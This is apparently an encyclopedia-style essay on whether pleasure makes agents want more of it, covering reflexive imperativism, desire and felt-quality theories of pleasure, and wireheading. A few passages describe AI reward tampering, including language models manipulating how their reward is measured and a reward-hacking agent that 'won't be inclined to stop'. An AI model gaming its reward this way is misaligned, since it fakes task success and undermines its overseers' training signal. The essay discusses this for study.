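# Does Happiness Make an Agent Want More of It? Pleasure, Motivation and Wireheading

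## What does it mean to say that happiness makes an agent want more?

Philosophers, psychologists, neuroscientists and, more recently, artificial intelligence researchers study how happiness relates to motivation. One central question is whether an agent that has felt happy will want more happiness because of it. An agent is anything that acts to bring things about, such as a person, a rat or perhaps a computer program.

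William Alston wrote in the encyclopedia article *Pleasure* (1967) that it seems clear to most people that getting pleasure from a thing leads a person to desire it. Some philosophers have gone further and argued that pleasure is the only thing anyone desires for its own sake, a view called psychological hedonism. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Pleasure* (2005), such theories were prominent in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, but twentieth-century thinkers widely rejected them. Newer science has restored some of pleasure's importance, but it also suggests that pleasure and motivation are less closely linked than either hedonists or ordinary people supposed.

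### The vocabulary

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Happiness* (2011) distinguishes two main senses of the word *happiness*, a state of mind and a life that goes well for the person leading it. According to the Happier Lives Institute's *What does happiness mean?* (2025), about two thirds of people define happiness as an emotional state, and in the other third of cases the word means well-being. The question of whether happiness makes an agent want more concerns a felt positive state, such as pleasure, joy or contentment. Judging that one's life is going well is different from feeling good, since a suffering artist might wholeheartedly affirm her life and feel dreadful most of the time.

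*Valence* is how pleasant or unpleasant an experience feels. Elation has positive valence, fear has negative valence, and seeing a pen on a desk usually has none.

*Desire* is harder to define. On the most widely held theory, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Desire* (2009), to desire something is to be disposed to take whatever actions one believes are likely to bring it about. On this definition, someone who stays on the sofa can still want a mango, because she would fetch one if it were less trouble. Some philosophers instead identify desire with a disposition to take pleasure in a thing. That would make the question too easy, since an agent set to enjoy something would come close to desiring it by definition, even if it never acted to get it. The action-based definition is better here because it leaves open whether feeling good leads to wanting.

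An agent desires something *intrinsically* if it wants the thing at least partly for its own sake, and *instrumentally* if it wants the thing as a means to something else. A person can want cheerfulness in both ways, because it is pleasant and because it makes her better company. An experience, by contrast, is *intrinsically motivating* if it can move its subject without a separate desire.

*Reinforcement* happens when the result of a behaviour makes that behaviour more likely in future. It is a kind of learning, and it can take place in a creature that has no idea what its behaviour will bring. (The philosopher Timothy Schroeder does identify desire with a form of reward-based learning. On the action-based definition, though, a habit that reinforcement has built up is not yet a desire.)

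Engineers reinforce behaviour in machines with a *reward signal*, a number that a learning algorithm uses to make some behaviour more likely. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) describes an agent that pushes objects around a simulated grid. At each step, its reward is the number of diamonds in a goal area minus the number of rocks there. We don't have to assume that the agent feels anything when this number goes up.

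The last term is *wireheading*. In its original sense, as defined on the online forum LessWrong, it means artificially stimulating the brain to produce pleasure, usually by sending an electric current into a reward or pleasure centre. Researchers also apply the word to machines. *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) uses it for agents that manipulate how their reward is measured instead of doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Everitt and colleagues prefer the broader term *reward tampering*, which covers any inappropriate influence on the process that produces reward, and they treat wireheading as one form of it. The human and machine versions have the same structure, but only the human version involves a good feeling by definition.

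### The argument in steps

Taken to its limit, the everyday inference from happiness to wanting more happiness goes like this:

1. The agent feels good.
2. Feeling good carries a push to continue the feeling.
3. The push becomes a lasting desire for states of that sort.
4. An agent that has this desire, and knows how to get such states, gets them.
5. In the extreme, the agent gives up everything else for them.

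The conclusion is a wirehead: a creature that has found the lever and will not leave it.

Step 2 is attractive because pleasure seems good and inviting to the person who has it, and so does whatever they take pleasure in. Some philosophers go further and hold that motivating us is part of what pleasantness is. Barlassina, in *Valence*, for instance, holds that a pleasant experience has the content of a command, "More of me!"

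Step 3 requires much more than step 2. The push to continue an experience ends when the experience does, but a lasting desire has to survive it, so the agent has to remember the experience, recognise other states as the same sort, and be ready to act for their sake later. Philosophers call a desire that persists in the background a *standing* desire, as opposed to an *occurrent* one, which is active in the mind at the moment. A creature without memory could enjoy every second of its life, with a push to continue each one, and never form a standing desire about tomorrow. Some ordinary pleasures also seem to leave no desire behind. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on pleasure mentions sights, sounds and fragrances that people enjoy without having wanted them beforehand or craving them afterwards. People often don't cling to them while they last, either, and if that is right,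 it casts some doubt on step 2 as well.

At step 4 the agent has to turn a desire into action, and it may not know how. Barlassina describes a parallel case involving misery, in which a person has been miserable for months and every strategy he has tried has failed. He still wants the misery to stop, but this desire no longer leads him to try anything. A desire for happiness could presumably also fail to produce action. It could also lose to another desire whenever the two conflict.

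That possibility matters most for step 5. On the usual account, one desire is stronger than another if the agent would act on it when she believes she cannot satisfy both and all else is equal. So step 5 requires a desire for good feeling that is stronger than every other desire the agent has. Psychological hedonism would supply one. If pleasure is the only thing anyone wants for its own sake, all other aims are means to it, and the agent has no reason to pursue them once she has a more direct route to pleasure. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy distinguishes this doctrine from weaker versions, on which desires for pleasure and for the avoidance of pain often or always have some influence on behaviour. Hardly anyone disputes the weaker versions, but they don't support step 5, because a desire can influence behaviour and still be weaker than others. Plato and Aristotle both took the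 pull of pleasure seriously, but they thought that people have other ultimate goals as well, and compete for honours or seek revenge without doing it for the pleasure.

A claim like step 5 also appears in writing about machines. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) warned that an agent which hacks its reward function and finds an easy way to get high reward "won't be inclined to stop". This worry doesn't depend on step 1, since the reward is only a number.

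### Three claims and one song

The argument combines three claims. The *prolonging claim* (step 2) is that while a state feels good, the feeling motivates the agent to prolong that state. The *repeating claim* (steps 3 and 4 together) is that after a state has felt good, the agent has some motivation to get it again. The *priority claim* (step 5) is that the agent puts getting the good feeling above its other aims.

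Suppose Ana is cooking when the radio plays a song she has never heard, and she enjoys it. She turns off the tap to hear it better, and she would object if someone changed the station, so the prolonging claim is true of her. When the song ends, she doesn't look up the title, then or later. She would enjoy the song if it came on again, but she does nothing to make that happen, so the repeating claim is false of her. The priority claim is also false of her, because if a friend had phoned halfway through the song wanting company, she would have switched off the radio and gone out. None of this is a reason to doubt that she enjoyed the song.

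Ben hears the same broadcast, writes down the title and plays the song every evening for a month, so the repeating claim is true of him. But he also leaves when the friend rings. The priority claim would be true only of a listener who let the phone ring every evening, whatever the friend needed.

The claims can also come apart in the other direction. Someone may look forward to hearing a song tomorrow and be quite content for it to end now, since a song that never ended would be a torment. Another listener might ignore the phone until the last chorus and then forget the song altogether, in which case the feeling had priority for three minutes and left no wish to repeat it. Evidence for one of the claims is therefore not automatically evidence for the others, and a good deal of confusion comes from treating it as if it were. (Ben's playlist is sometimes all that people have in mind when they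 say that everyone is really after happiness.)

The word "more" is also ambiguous, because it can mean more of the feeling or more of the thing that caused it. The philosopher Carruthers, in *Pleasure and Desire*, reports that most philosophers analyse pleasures as experiences that one wants to have or to continue. He objects that someone who takes pleasure in completing an onerous task rarely wants the task to go on, or wants to start another. That seems right about the task, but someone who has just finished a tax return might still want the relief to last a while. The example shows that pleasure need not make someone want more of its object, but it does little to undermine the claim that people want the feeling itself to continue.

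The opposite separation is more damaging to the five-step argument. Pleasure generally seems to direct people's attention and motivation towards the things they are enjoying, and towards prospects that are pleasant to imagine, more than towards the pleasure itself. If so, Ben wants the song, and he might see no point in a pill that gave him the same feeling in silence. An agent like Ben will keep going back to the things that please it but have no motive to wirehead, because wireheading delivers the feeling without the things. Steps 3 to 5 need an agent that wants the *feeling*, and going back to a song is weak evidence of that. Moods are different, because a diffuse good mood may have no object. If being cheerful makes a person want more of anything, it would have to be the mood itself.

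### What depends on the answer

Whether happiness makes an agent want more of it affects how much behaviour reveals about feeling. Rats and newborns can't say whether they are enjoying themselves, so researchers infer pleasure from their expressions and from what they will work to get. If pleasure reliably produces pursuit, and little else does, the inference is a good one. It is weaker if the brain produces pleasure and pursuit by partly separate systems, as the neuroscientist Kent Berridge has long argued. Addiction gives some reason for caution, because an addict can go on craving a drug long after it has stopped giving any pleasure. The philosopher Galen Strawson imagined beings that can feel pleasure and displeasure but have no disposition to act. If such beings are possible, an observer who looked only at their behaviour would miss their happiness. An observer could make the opposite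 mistake with a machine, since a reward signal can thoroughly shape a program's behaviour whether or not the program feels anything.

The answer also bears on whether a very happy mind would neglect its other aims. Only the priority claim raises this worry. A mind that savours its good states and returns to them when it has time, but still responds when it is needed, is no threat to its own projects or to anyone who relies on it. We can easily observe in daily life that happy agents come back for more, but this does not show that they would drop everything else to do so.

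Could a mind be happy without seeking happiness at all? Several contemplative traditions have recommended something close to this. Buddhist commentators distinguish joyful interest from ease using the example of a hot, weary traveller in the desert. He feels something like joyful interest when he hears of a pool of water in a shady wood and then sees it, and something like ease when he is enjoying the water or resting afterwards. Meditators are supposed to prefer ease, apparently because it involves less eagerness and strain. A mind that could stay in the resting traveller's condition might be happy for as long as it liked without seeking anything.

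If pleasure and motivation had no close connection, however, it would be mysterious why animals pursue pleasure rather than avoid or ignore it. Alston and other philosophers argued from this that pleasure must by nature be connected with impulse or desire. If they were right, happiness always includes some motivation to seek more of it, though that motivation could be very weak.

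## Is a push to continue part of what it is to feel good?

If pleasure is by nature connected with impulse, as Alston argued, a definition of pleasure should mention the impulse, and two famous definitions do. Immanuel Kant, in section 10 of the *Critique of Judgment* (1790), defined pleasure as the consciousness that a representation (roughly, a perception or a thought) affects the subject's state in a way "tending to preserve a continuance of that state" (James Creed Meredith's translation). Herbert Spencer, in the second edition of *The Principles of Psychology* (1870), gave "a feeling which we seek to bring into consciousness and retain there" as an equivalent for the word "pleasure".

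Kant's definition contains only the prolonging claim, because it concerns a state that the subject is already in. Spencer's also contains much of the repeating claim, because it includes bringing a feeling into consciousness as well as retaining it, and a person brings a feeling into consciousness when she doesn't yet have it. Neither definition covers priority. Kant even held that pleasure in beautiful things involves no interest in whether the thing exists, so for him the pull to stay in a state was separate from desire for an object.

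A definition can't settle whether feeling good includes a push to continue, though. If "pleasure" just means a feeling that we try to retain, then a fragrance that someone enjoys but makes no effort to keep smelling was never a pleasure, and that seems to reflect the definition more than the fragrance. It would be better to have a testable account of how a feeling could contain a push.

### Reflexive imperativism

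In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward (2019) try to give one. They start from intentionalism, the view that what an experience feels like depends on its content. For instance, a visual experience of a tomato represents something red, and intentionalists think this explains why the tomato looks the way it does. Pleasantness seems harder to explain this way. If an experience represents that my neck is warm, that may explain why my neck feels warm, but it doesn't explain why the warmth is nice.

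Their solution depends on a distinction between two kinds of content, which is easiest to see in sentences. "Sam is closing the door" has *indicative* content. Its function is to carry information, it is true or false, and a listener takes it up correctly by forming a belief. "Sam, close the door!" has *imperative* content. Its function is to direct someone to do something. It can't be true or false, but it has a satisfaction condition, which Sam meets if and only if he closes the door, and he takes it up correctly by forming a motivation. Barlassina and Hayward think that mental states divide in the same way, into Indicators and Commands. (Nobody has to issue a Command in this sense. An itch with the content "Scratch!" is just a state whose function is to produce scratching.)

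On their theory, a pleasant experience P usually has two parts. One is an Indicator, which represents, for example, that the neck is in a certain condition. The other is a Command with the content "More of P!", where P is the whole experience, including the Command. An unpleasant experience U contains "Less of U!" instead. The theory is called *reflexive* imperativism because the Command is directed at the experience that contains it. All pleasant experiences feel good because they contain a Command of this kind, and their other parts account for the difference between an orgasm and a glass of white wine. An experience might also consist only of the Command, in which case it would be pure elation, a good mood about nothing in particular.

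Barlassina and Hayward want the theory to explain why the motivational force of pleasantness is *intrinsic*, meaning that it doesn't depend on a further desire, and *self-directed*. Seeing a red apple makes someone reach for it only if she already wants an apple, but they think a person who says that an experience feels bad has fully explained why he wants to be rid of it. Imperative content supplies intrinsic force because taking it up correctly means becoming motivated. The force is self-directed because it pushes for or against the experience that has it. Hunger can also motivate without a further desire, but it motivates eating, and mild hunger may feel neither good nor bad.

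In an important footnote, they add that intrinsic force is a disposition to motivate, which may never show itself. A sudden distraction can draw someone's attention away from an unpleasant experience, so that no motivation forms. Or the motivation may form but be outweighed by a stronger one, as when a marathon runner puts up with the pain because she wants above all to reach the finishing line. So a state with the content "More of P!" doesn't guarantee that its subject will get more of P, or even try to.

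The philosopher Colin Klein had already proposed that unpleasantness involves a Command about a sensation, but he placed the Command in a second mental state directed at the sensation, so the sensation itself contains no push. Barlassina and Hayward argue instead that the push is part of the experience. They give the case of a smoker who has an urge to feel smoke hitting the back of her throat while she is feeling it. If such an urge were enough to make a sensation pleasant, she would enjoy it, but smokers know that the sensation is often neutral and sometimes nasty.

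Barlassina and Hayward also cite a patient whom Ploner and colleagues described in 1999, a 57-year-old man whose stroke had damaged the brain areas that process bodily sensation. Laser pulses to his left hand caused no sensation of pain at any intensity up to 600 millijoules, although 200 millijoules was enough to cause pain in his right. From 350 millijoules upwards, he reported something "clearly unpleasant" that he wanted to avoid, but he could not say where it was or whether it was hot, cold or like a pinprick. He seems to have had no sensation for a second mental state to be about. Barlassina and Hayward conclude that his experience consisted only of "Less of me!" The case suggests that unpleasantness and the wish to be rid of it can remain together when almost every other part of the experience is gone. But he is only one patient, and the feeling was a bad one. Most of the evidence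 in this debate comes from pain, and applying it to pleasure requires a further argument.

### What is the coffee drinker after?

Barlassina and Hayward (2019), in *Loopy Regulations*, use a cup of coffee to show how a pleasure can regulate itself. The pleasure of tasting your morning coffee motivates you to drink more of it, and drinking more gives you another pleasant taste. On their model the loop has four stages:

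1. You take a sip and have a pleasant experience, with the content "More of this experience!"
2. That content motivates you to have more of the experience.
3. Your decision-making system, meaning whatever in the mind turns motivations into plans, works out that the best way to get more of it is to take another sip.
4. You take the sip, you have another pleasant experience, and the loop starts again.

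The coffee enters only at the third stage, as a means to the experience. If there were a better means, the same motivation would lead the drinker to prefer it. Their own example is a man who eats a brownie slowly to get as much pleasure from it as he can. Nothing in the four stages ends the loop. The drinker stops because the cup is empty, the sixth sip is less pleasant than the first, or he has a train to catch.

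Two rival theories explain the coffee example differently. *Imperative Transparency* (Martínez 2021) defends one of them, first-order imperativism, as an account of pain. On this theory, the Command concerns the body or the world, not an experience. The unpleasantness of a sprained ankle has a content like "See to it that this damage does not exist!" Applied to coffee, the theory gives "Get more of this coffee!" The drinker then pursues the coffee, and the next pleasant taste is a by-product of getting it.

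The other rival is evaluativism, which Carruthers defends for all pleasant and unpleasant states in *Valence and Value* (2018). Evaluativists hold that an experience is pleasant because it represents its object as good, with no appeal to commands. Carruthers adds that this representation is *nonconceptual*, so a creature could have it without the concept of goodness. The coffee tastes pleasant because the experience presents it as good. This is supposed to draw the drinker towards the coffee, so that is what he pursues on this view too.

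All three theories predict that the drinker will take another sip, so watching people drink coffee won't decide between them. They differ when someone can have the experience without the object, for example if the drinker is offered a perfect imitation of the taste with no coffee involved. If reflexive imperativism is right, his pleasure gives him a motive to accept. On the other two theories it doesn't, and he would need an additional desire about his own experiences.

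### Evidence that the feeling is the target

Taking painkillers is the simplest evidence for self-directed motivation. A woman who sprains her ankle and takes a tablet knows it won't mend the ankle. She wants the pain to stop, and a Command to repair the damage doesn't explain why she wants that.

In earlier work, Martínez answered that pain can become like spam, an insistent request that the sufferer can do nothing more about, and that people generally try to silence such requests. Barlassina and Hayward object that someone with a hurt ankle wants the pain to stop straight away, when she could still put ice on the ankle or see a doctor. If Martínez replied that any insistent and distracting Command counts as spam, the theory would be wrong about pleasure, because an orgasm is also very insistent and distracting, and people don't generally want to silence it.

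Barlassina and Hayward argue against evaluativism with the example of a hot pepper. You bite into a habanero and drink milk, even though you know that your mouth isn't damaged. If the unpleasantness represented damage as bad, you ought to discount it, since you know it is false. David Bain, another evaluativist, points out that illusions persist even when you know they are false, as when a stick in water still looks bent. Barlassina and Hayward accept this about how things appear, but say it doesn't explain why you *act* on an appearance you know to be false. Their reply is good but perhaps not decisive. Someone may be certain that a glass floor is safe and still refuse to step on it, which suggests that some appearances of badness do move people who don't believe them. A reflexive imperativist would say that this person is avoiding the fear rather than the drop, but that is the point in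 dispute.

Barlassina (2020), in *Beyond good and bad*, presses the case against Carruthers with four stories in which feeling good or bad comes apart from something's seeming good or bad:

- Olivia is hungry and has left her wallet at home. The cake in the shop window looks wonderful to her, but her desire for it is unpleasant and she would like to be rid of it.
- A general and a saint have saved a village, and both feel proud. Their pride represents what they did as good. The general's pride is pleasant, and the saint's is unpleasant because she thinks she ought to be humble.
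- A man full of anaesthetic looks in the mirror at what his dentist has done. His mouth looks terrible to him and he feels nothing about it either way.
- Jean-Paul wakes up miserable. Nothing in his life seems bad to him, and his misery isn't about anything, but he would like it to go away.

Reflexive imperativism explains all four cases in the same way. The saint's pride contains "Get less of me!" and the general's contains "Get more of me!", whatever else the two states represent. Barlassina allows that Carruthers might be able to answer each case separately, but thinks he would have to amend a different part of his theory each time.

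The stories aren't equally strong. The dentist's chair case works only if the visual experience itself represents the mouth as bad, rather than the man merely judging that it is. Barlassina stipulates this, and an evaluativist can reject the stipulation. The saint's case works only if she feels no pleasure at all, but many people would expect her to have mixed feelings. Jean-Paul's case is the hardest to explain away, because if his misery has no object, there is nothing for it to represent as bad. Good moods that have no object raise the same problem.

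Another of Barlassina and Hayward's arguments seems to prove less than they think. One of them reports that he often eats a whole packet of crisps that he finds disgusting. They say that if the unpleasantness had the content "Get less of that food!", he ought to stop. But by the same reasoning, "Less of this experience!" ought to stop him too. They can explain why it doesn't with their proviso that other motivations can outweigh an unpleasant feeling, but a first-order imperativist can use the same proviso. Their model also includes a planning stage between the feeling and any motivation about crisps, where the connection can break. That makes the inversion easier to understand, but it doesn't make the argument the "devastating objection" they call it.

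### Is the self-direction an illusion?

Martínez now agrees that first-order imperativism can't explain the self-directed force of pain. But he thinks there is no such force, and that philosophers who find it in their experience are under an "illusion of reflexivity".

His main argument is about what we notice when we attend to an experience. Gilbert Harman famously claimed that if you look at a tree and try to attend to your visual experience, you will find only features of the tree. Martínez thinks that pain is similar, except that its content is imperative. If you attend to a pain, you find some part of your body and an urgent demand that you do something about it. In his view, taking unpleasantness to be about the pain is the same mistake as taking the blue of the sky to be a feature of your own sensation.

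He still has to explain the painkillers, and he does so with research on what psychologists call experiential avoidance. People with a phobia of spiders spend less time than others looking at pictures of spiders. The avoidance starts quickly and doesn't seem to result from conscious reasoning, but no psychologist concludes that the sight of a spider contains a command to stop seeing it. A general way of coping with threats shuts the experience out. Martínez suggests that much the same happens with pain. Studies of pain patients distinguish people who treat pain as a temporary nuisance from people who organise their behaviour around avoiding it, and the avoiders tend to be more anxious. The standard questionnaire on the subject includes the item "as soon as pain comes on I take medication to reduce it", and not everyone agrees with it. If reaching for the tablets were built into unpleasantness,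 it is a little surprising that people differ so much. (The proviso could absorb this as well, if the people who confront their pain have the same push and override it.)

Martínez also doubts that evolution would produce a state whose function was to get rid of itself. He compares such a state to Marvin Minsky's "useless machine", which, when switched on, only switched itself off. On his view, getting rid of a pain helps an animal only so far as it protects the body, so the Command is about protecting the body.

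Martínez restricts his paper to pain and says that pleasure needs separate treatment. The argument from attention applies quite well to pleasure, because people who enjoy a song mostly attend to the song. But attention and motivation can have different targets. Someone who runs a hot bath purely for the feeling will attend to the warm water once she is in it. The research on avoidance applies less easily, because an anxious habit of shutting out threats can't explain why someone wants a good mood to last. A first-order theorist would need another mechanism for that.

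The philosopher Antti Kauppinen extends the argument to pleasure in *Relational Imperativism About Affective Valence* (2020). He holds that pleasant experiences contain Commands about the sort of thing the experience presents. The pleasure of eating a perfect strawberry, he says, motivates him to taste more strawberries, not to pursue more pleasure. He thinks unpleasant emotions are even clearer examples. A grieving person wants the dead person back, and the grief itself doesn't move them to take a pill against grief. An animal afraid of a lion runs away. If its fear motivated it only to get rid of the fear, the animal ought to prefer a pill that did this more effectively than running.

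Barlassina's answer to a similar problem about thirst weakens the fear example. He says that an unpleasant thirst contains two Commands, "Drink water!" and "Get less of me!". Drinking satisfies both, whereas suppressing the thirst would satisfy only the second. Running from the lion likewise deals with both the danger and the fear. Grief is more difficult for the theory because nothing can satisfy the wish to have the dead person back. Only the Command against the grief can be satisfied, so the pill should look attractive. Some people do drink to dull their grief, but others would be horrified by the suggestion. A defender of the theory has to say that these people do wish to feel better, though they would deny it, and that loyalty or something like it outweighs that wish.

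The strawberry example doesn't separate the two theories well, because Kauppinen explains that to want more strawberries here is to want "more of the pleasing sensation", which is close to "More of P!" The theories differ more over pleasures that aren't sensations. Kauppinen analyses a fan's pleasure in her team's victory as a direction to attend to the victory and look for more of the same. On this analysis, her pleasure gives her no motive to welcome a false report that the team has won again. Reflexive imperativism implies that it gives her at least a slight one, because the false report would bring back the feeling. It's hard to be confident which is true of actual fans.

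Kauppinen accepts that people want to avoid bad feelings, but he attributes this to a separate background concern, "Let me not undergo unpleasant experiences!", which he thinks nearly everyone happens to have. His evidence is that we want to avoid unpleasantness even while we are enjoying ourselves, when no unpleasant experience is present to push us. This is good evidence that the background concern exists, but it isn't evidence that unpleasant experiences lack a push of their own, since a person could have both. If Kauppinen is right, though, and the wish to hold on to good feelings is also a separate concern, then an agent without that wish could be delighted by strawberries and go back for them every day while having no interest in its own delight.

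### Does the feeling move anyone unaided?

Jennifer Corns attacks a different part of the theory. In *Unpleasantness, Motivational Oomph, and Painfulness* (2014), she argued that unpleasantness and motivational force can each occur without the other. If so, the fact that an experience feels bad doesn't by itself explain why anyone tries to end it. Barlassina and Hayward mention her as a dissenter but don't argue with her at length. Their proviso suggests they would reply that an unpleasant state that moves nobody still has the power to motivate, but something is preventing it from doing so.

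That reply is legitimate when we can say what got in the way, as we can with the marathon runner who doesn't sit down. It is less satisfying for certain rats with damage to the amygdala, a structure deep in the brain. These rats refuse salty solutions, although they react to the taste with the facial expressions rats normally show to something pleasant. Barlassina and Hayward suggest that the taste still has the content "More of this experience!" and that the damage makes the rat's decision-making system produce "Don't eat salt!" regardless. They may be right, but the only sign of a push here is the pleasure, and we can't infer the push from the pleasure without assuming that the two always go together, which is the point in dispute.

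A glass that nobody drops is still fragile, but we know this because similar glasses have broken. For pleasure, the corresponding evidence is that people usually try to continue what they enjoy. This supports a common connection between pleasure and a push to continue, which we would also expect on Kauppinen's more modest view. He calls the force of feelings "inherent" instead of "intrinsic", meaning that a feeling can motivate without an earlier desire but doesn't have to. The strongest counterexample to Barlassina and Hayward would be someone who enjoys a state without distractions or competing aims and has no inclination at all for it to continue. Some calm pleasures may be like this.

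### Which claims would the theory establish?

If reflexive imperativism is true, a modest form of the prolonging claim is also true. Every pleasant experience would dispose its subject to seek more of it, and the subject wouldn't need to learn this disposition or have any opinion about happiness. The disposition might be weak, and many things could defeat it.

Barlassina's formulations have changed, however, on a point that affects the repeating claim. In *More of me! Less of me!*, Barlassina and Hayward wrote in a footnote that these Commands direct us to produce more of the *token* experience, the particular one now going on. In *Beyond good and bad*, Barlassina reads "me" as the *type*, so the content becomes "Get more of the type of experience of which I am a token!" On the token reading, only a longer experience counts, so it is too late once a song has finished, whereas on the type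 reading, hearing the song again tomorrow would count as well.

Even on the type reading, the Command is part of the experience and disappears with it, so any later motivation has to come from something else, such as learning or imagination. In Barlassina and Hayward's account of learning, when a creature tries several ways of attracting a mate and one works, the pleasant experience that results acts as a reward, and the creature uses that method again later. As for imagination, Barlassina thinks that when you choose from a menu, you imagine tasting the pizza, and that the imagined taste is itself pleasant and so contains its own "Get more of me!" You order the pizza instead of just imagining it because only ordering solves the problem of what to eat. A remembered pleasure could motivate someone in the same way whenever they imagined having it again. But Ana never imagines hearing her song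 again, and the theory doesn't require her to.

The type reading also leaves open how broad the type is. This morning's taste of coffee is an instance of tasting coffee, of tasting something, and of feeling good. If the Command concerns tasting coffee, an electrode that produced bliss with no flavour would not satisfy it, and the drinker's pleasure gives him no reason to want one. If it concerns feeling good in general, the electrode would satisfy it. Barlassina says that the decision-making system treats real and imagined tastes as the same type, but that doesn't settle how much further the type extends. Pure elation avoids the problem because it consists only of pleasantness, so more of that experience could only be more pleasantness.

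The theory by itself doesn't support the priority claim. "More of P!" is one motivation among others, and Barlassina thinks that most of our motivations to act on the world don't come from pleasant or unpleasant experiences. His example is the motor commands that moved his fingers as he typed.

His model of the menu could still give pleasure priority, however. On that model, the decision-making system compares the imagined options and selects the one that feels most pleasant. If people made *every* decision this way, the greatest imagined pleasure would always determine what they chose. Carruthers objects that people sometimes die for a revolution they can hardly expect to enjoy. Barlassina answers that such people identify with their group so completely that they can imagine themselves surviving in it. He cites research in which intense collective experiences and a sense of oneness with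 the group preceded extreme self-sacrifice among fundamentalists, insurgents and tribal warriors. Those findings fit his answer, but they fit equally well with the simpler idea that people who feel at one with a group care a great deal about what happens to it. Kauppinen rejects the general model. He grants that anticipated pleasure may settle whether we go to the cinema or a restaurant, but he thinks that deliberation also depends on what we believe to be right and on our existing plans and commitments.

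## Can an experience feel good and leave its subject unmoved?

If you ask someone why she wants her massage to go on, she will probably tell you that it is pleasant. On her account the pleasantness comes first and explains the wanting. Some philosophers reverse the order and hold that the massage is pleasant because she wants to be feeling it. If they are right, a pleasure without any desire is impossible. If pleasantness is just a way of feeling, desire will usually follow, but it could fail to. (Reflexive imperativism puts the push inside the feeling, so on that theory too a pleasure always has some power to move its subject.)

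### Pleasant because wanted

In *The reduction of sensory pleasure to desire*, Heathwood (2007) defends the desire theory for pleasant sensations such as tastes, smells and warmth. Its main attraction is that it identifies something these sensations share, even though they seem to have no feeling in common. Sunbathing feels nothing like drinking a cold beer, but in both cases the person wants to be having the sensation. The theory also explains why pleasantness and unpleasantness are opposites, since wanting a sensation is the opposite of wanting not to have it.

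Heathwood defines pleasure in terms of desire, revising the definition to avoid counterexamples. Someone who cleans a cut with alcohol may want to feel the sting because it shows that the alcohol is working, but the sting isn't a pleasure. So the desire has to be intrinsic. An adult tracks down a sugary cereal he loved as a child and finds it far too sweet. He wanted that taste for its own sake until it was in his mouth, so the desire has to be present at the same time as the sensation. His old desire might linger for a moment, but it is for a *kind* of taste, not the particular taste he is now getting. So the desire also has to be about the particular sensation, which philosophers call a *de re* desire. On the final definition, a sensation S is a pleasure at time *t* if and only if, at *t*, its subject intrinsically desires of S itself that it be occurring then.

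This desire is only for the present, so a person can want this taste now and have no preference about the next ten seconds. Richard Brandt's earlier version of the theory, much like Spencer's definition, required a pleasant experience to make the person want it to continue. Heathwood thinks a case from the philosopher David Perry counts against this requirement. Perry observed that he might happen to pass a garden and enjoy the scent of the flowers without the least inclination to linger or go back. So Heathwood, one of the desire theory's leading defenders, accepts that a person can enjoy some experiences without being motivated to continue them.

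The theory gives even less support to the claim about repetition. A particular taste is an event that happens only once. Tomorrow's spoonful would be a different event, so wanting it requires a different desire. Heathwood explains that people want pleasures in advance because they know they will want the sensation once they have it. But this requires someone to predict her own reaction and to care now about a desire she doesn't have yet.

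Some philosophers object that nobody can want what they already have. L. W. Sumner holds that desires are always about the future. If he is right, the theory has to go back to something like Brandt's version. Heathwood answers with the example of a man whose dirty car is standing in the rain. When a neighbour assumes he would prefer it in the garage, the man replies that he wants it right where it is, because the rain will wash it. He seems to be using "want" correctly, even though the car is already where he wants it.

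But it also shows how weak Heathwood's sense of desire is. To desire something, in his sense, is to favour it, or give it a mental "thumbs up", and we can favour things without having any tendency to act on them. Favouring alone doesn't count as desire on the action-based definition. So his theory allows a pleasure that leaves its subject unmoved, but only if the subject favours it.

Another objection comes from Fred Feldman, who imagined a researcher making himself dizzy, at first to study dizziness and later for its own sake. Feldman suggested that the dizziness might still not be a pleasure. Heathwood replies that to favour a sensation for its own sake is to be attracted to it, which entails liking it, which entails finding it pleasant. If these steps hold, the claim that every pleasure involves a desire comes close to the claim that every pleasure involves liking, which hardly anyone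 who believes in pleasures that leave their subject unmoved would deny.

### Wanted because pleasant

Heathwood accepts that his order of explanation is less intuitive than the usual one. His view implies that the taste of Zoe's peach wouldn't have been pleasant if she hadn't wanted to be tasting it. In *The distinctive feeling theory of pleasure*, Bramble (2013) defends the usual order. He points out that the smell of jasmine from a garden seems pleasant before you have had a chance to take any attitude towards it.

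On Bramble's theory, an experience is pleasant because it contains a distinctive feeling. The feeling is scattered through the experience in amounts too small to notice one by one, which is why sunbathing and drinking beer don't seem alike. An orgasm contains a great deal of it at once. Aaron Smuts, another felt-quality theorist, holds only that pleasures feel good, and admits that this isn't very descriptive. In *Hedonic Tone and the Heterogeneity of Pleasure*, Labukt (2012) argues that neither introspection nor science clearly shows that pleasures lack a common quality. If they do lack one, he suggests, there may be several ways of feeling good.

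Bramble's main argument against the desire theory concerns experiences that people don't notice. He borrows Daniel Haybron's example of someone who has lived with a whining refrigerator for so long that he no longer hears it. When the compressor stops, he notices the silence, then realizes that he has a headache and that the noise had been spoiling his day. Bramble reasons that nobody can want an experience to stop while entirely unaware of it, so this one was unpleasant without being unwanted. If pleasures can go unnoticed in the same way, some of them are undesired.

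The example isn't conclusive, because the silence might be a new pleasure that leads the man to conclude that the noise had felt bad all along. Bramble's examples are also mostly of bad feelings. Heathwood and Feldman have replied to the argument, but Bramble judges in *Unknown pleasures* (2020) that neither reply succeeds.

Felt-quality theories must explain why creatures pursue pleasure at all, a puzzle that Alston raised. Bramble takes his version of it from J. N. Findlay. If pleasantness were just one more quality of experience, like loudness, a species that was indifferent to its own pleasures and cared only for yellow experiences would merely be different from us, but it seems much odder than that. Bramble answers, following Irwin Goldstein, that we are drawn to pleasure because we recognise that it is good. An ascetic who thinks warm baths are worthless may know that he would enjoy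 one and still have no motivation to take it. Bramble also claims that people in an existential crisis, who come to think that nothing is worth anything, still feel pleasures and pains but no longer care about them.

If that description is accurate, these people have pleasures that don't move them. But Bramble gives no evidence that they still feel pleasure, and someone who lies in bed all day without opening the window may not be enjoying much. The ascetic is a better example, though a more limited one, because what he lacks is a motive to *get into* the bath. Once in it, he might find it hard to get out. His case counts against the idea that expecting a pleasure always motivates, but not against the prolonging claim.

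Bramble's answer also requires cats to have some sense that their pleasures are good, which he is willing to accept. Others will find it easier to believe that a cat is drawn to a saucer of milk without having any view about the milk's value.

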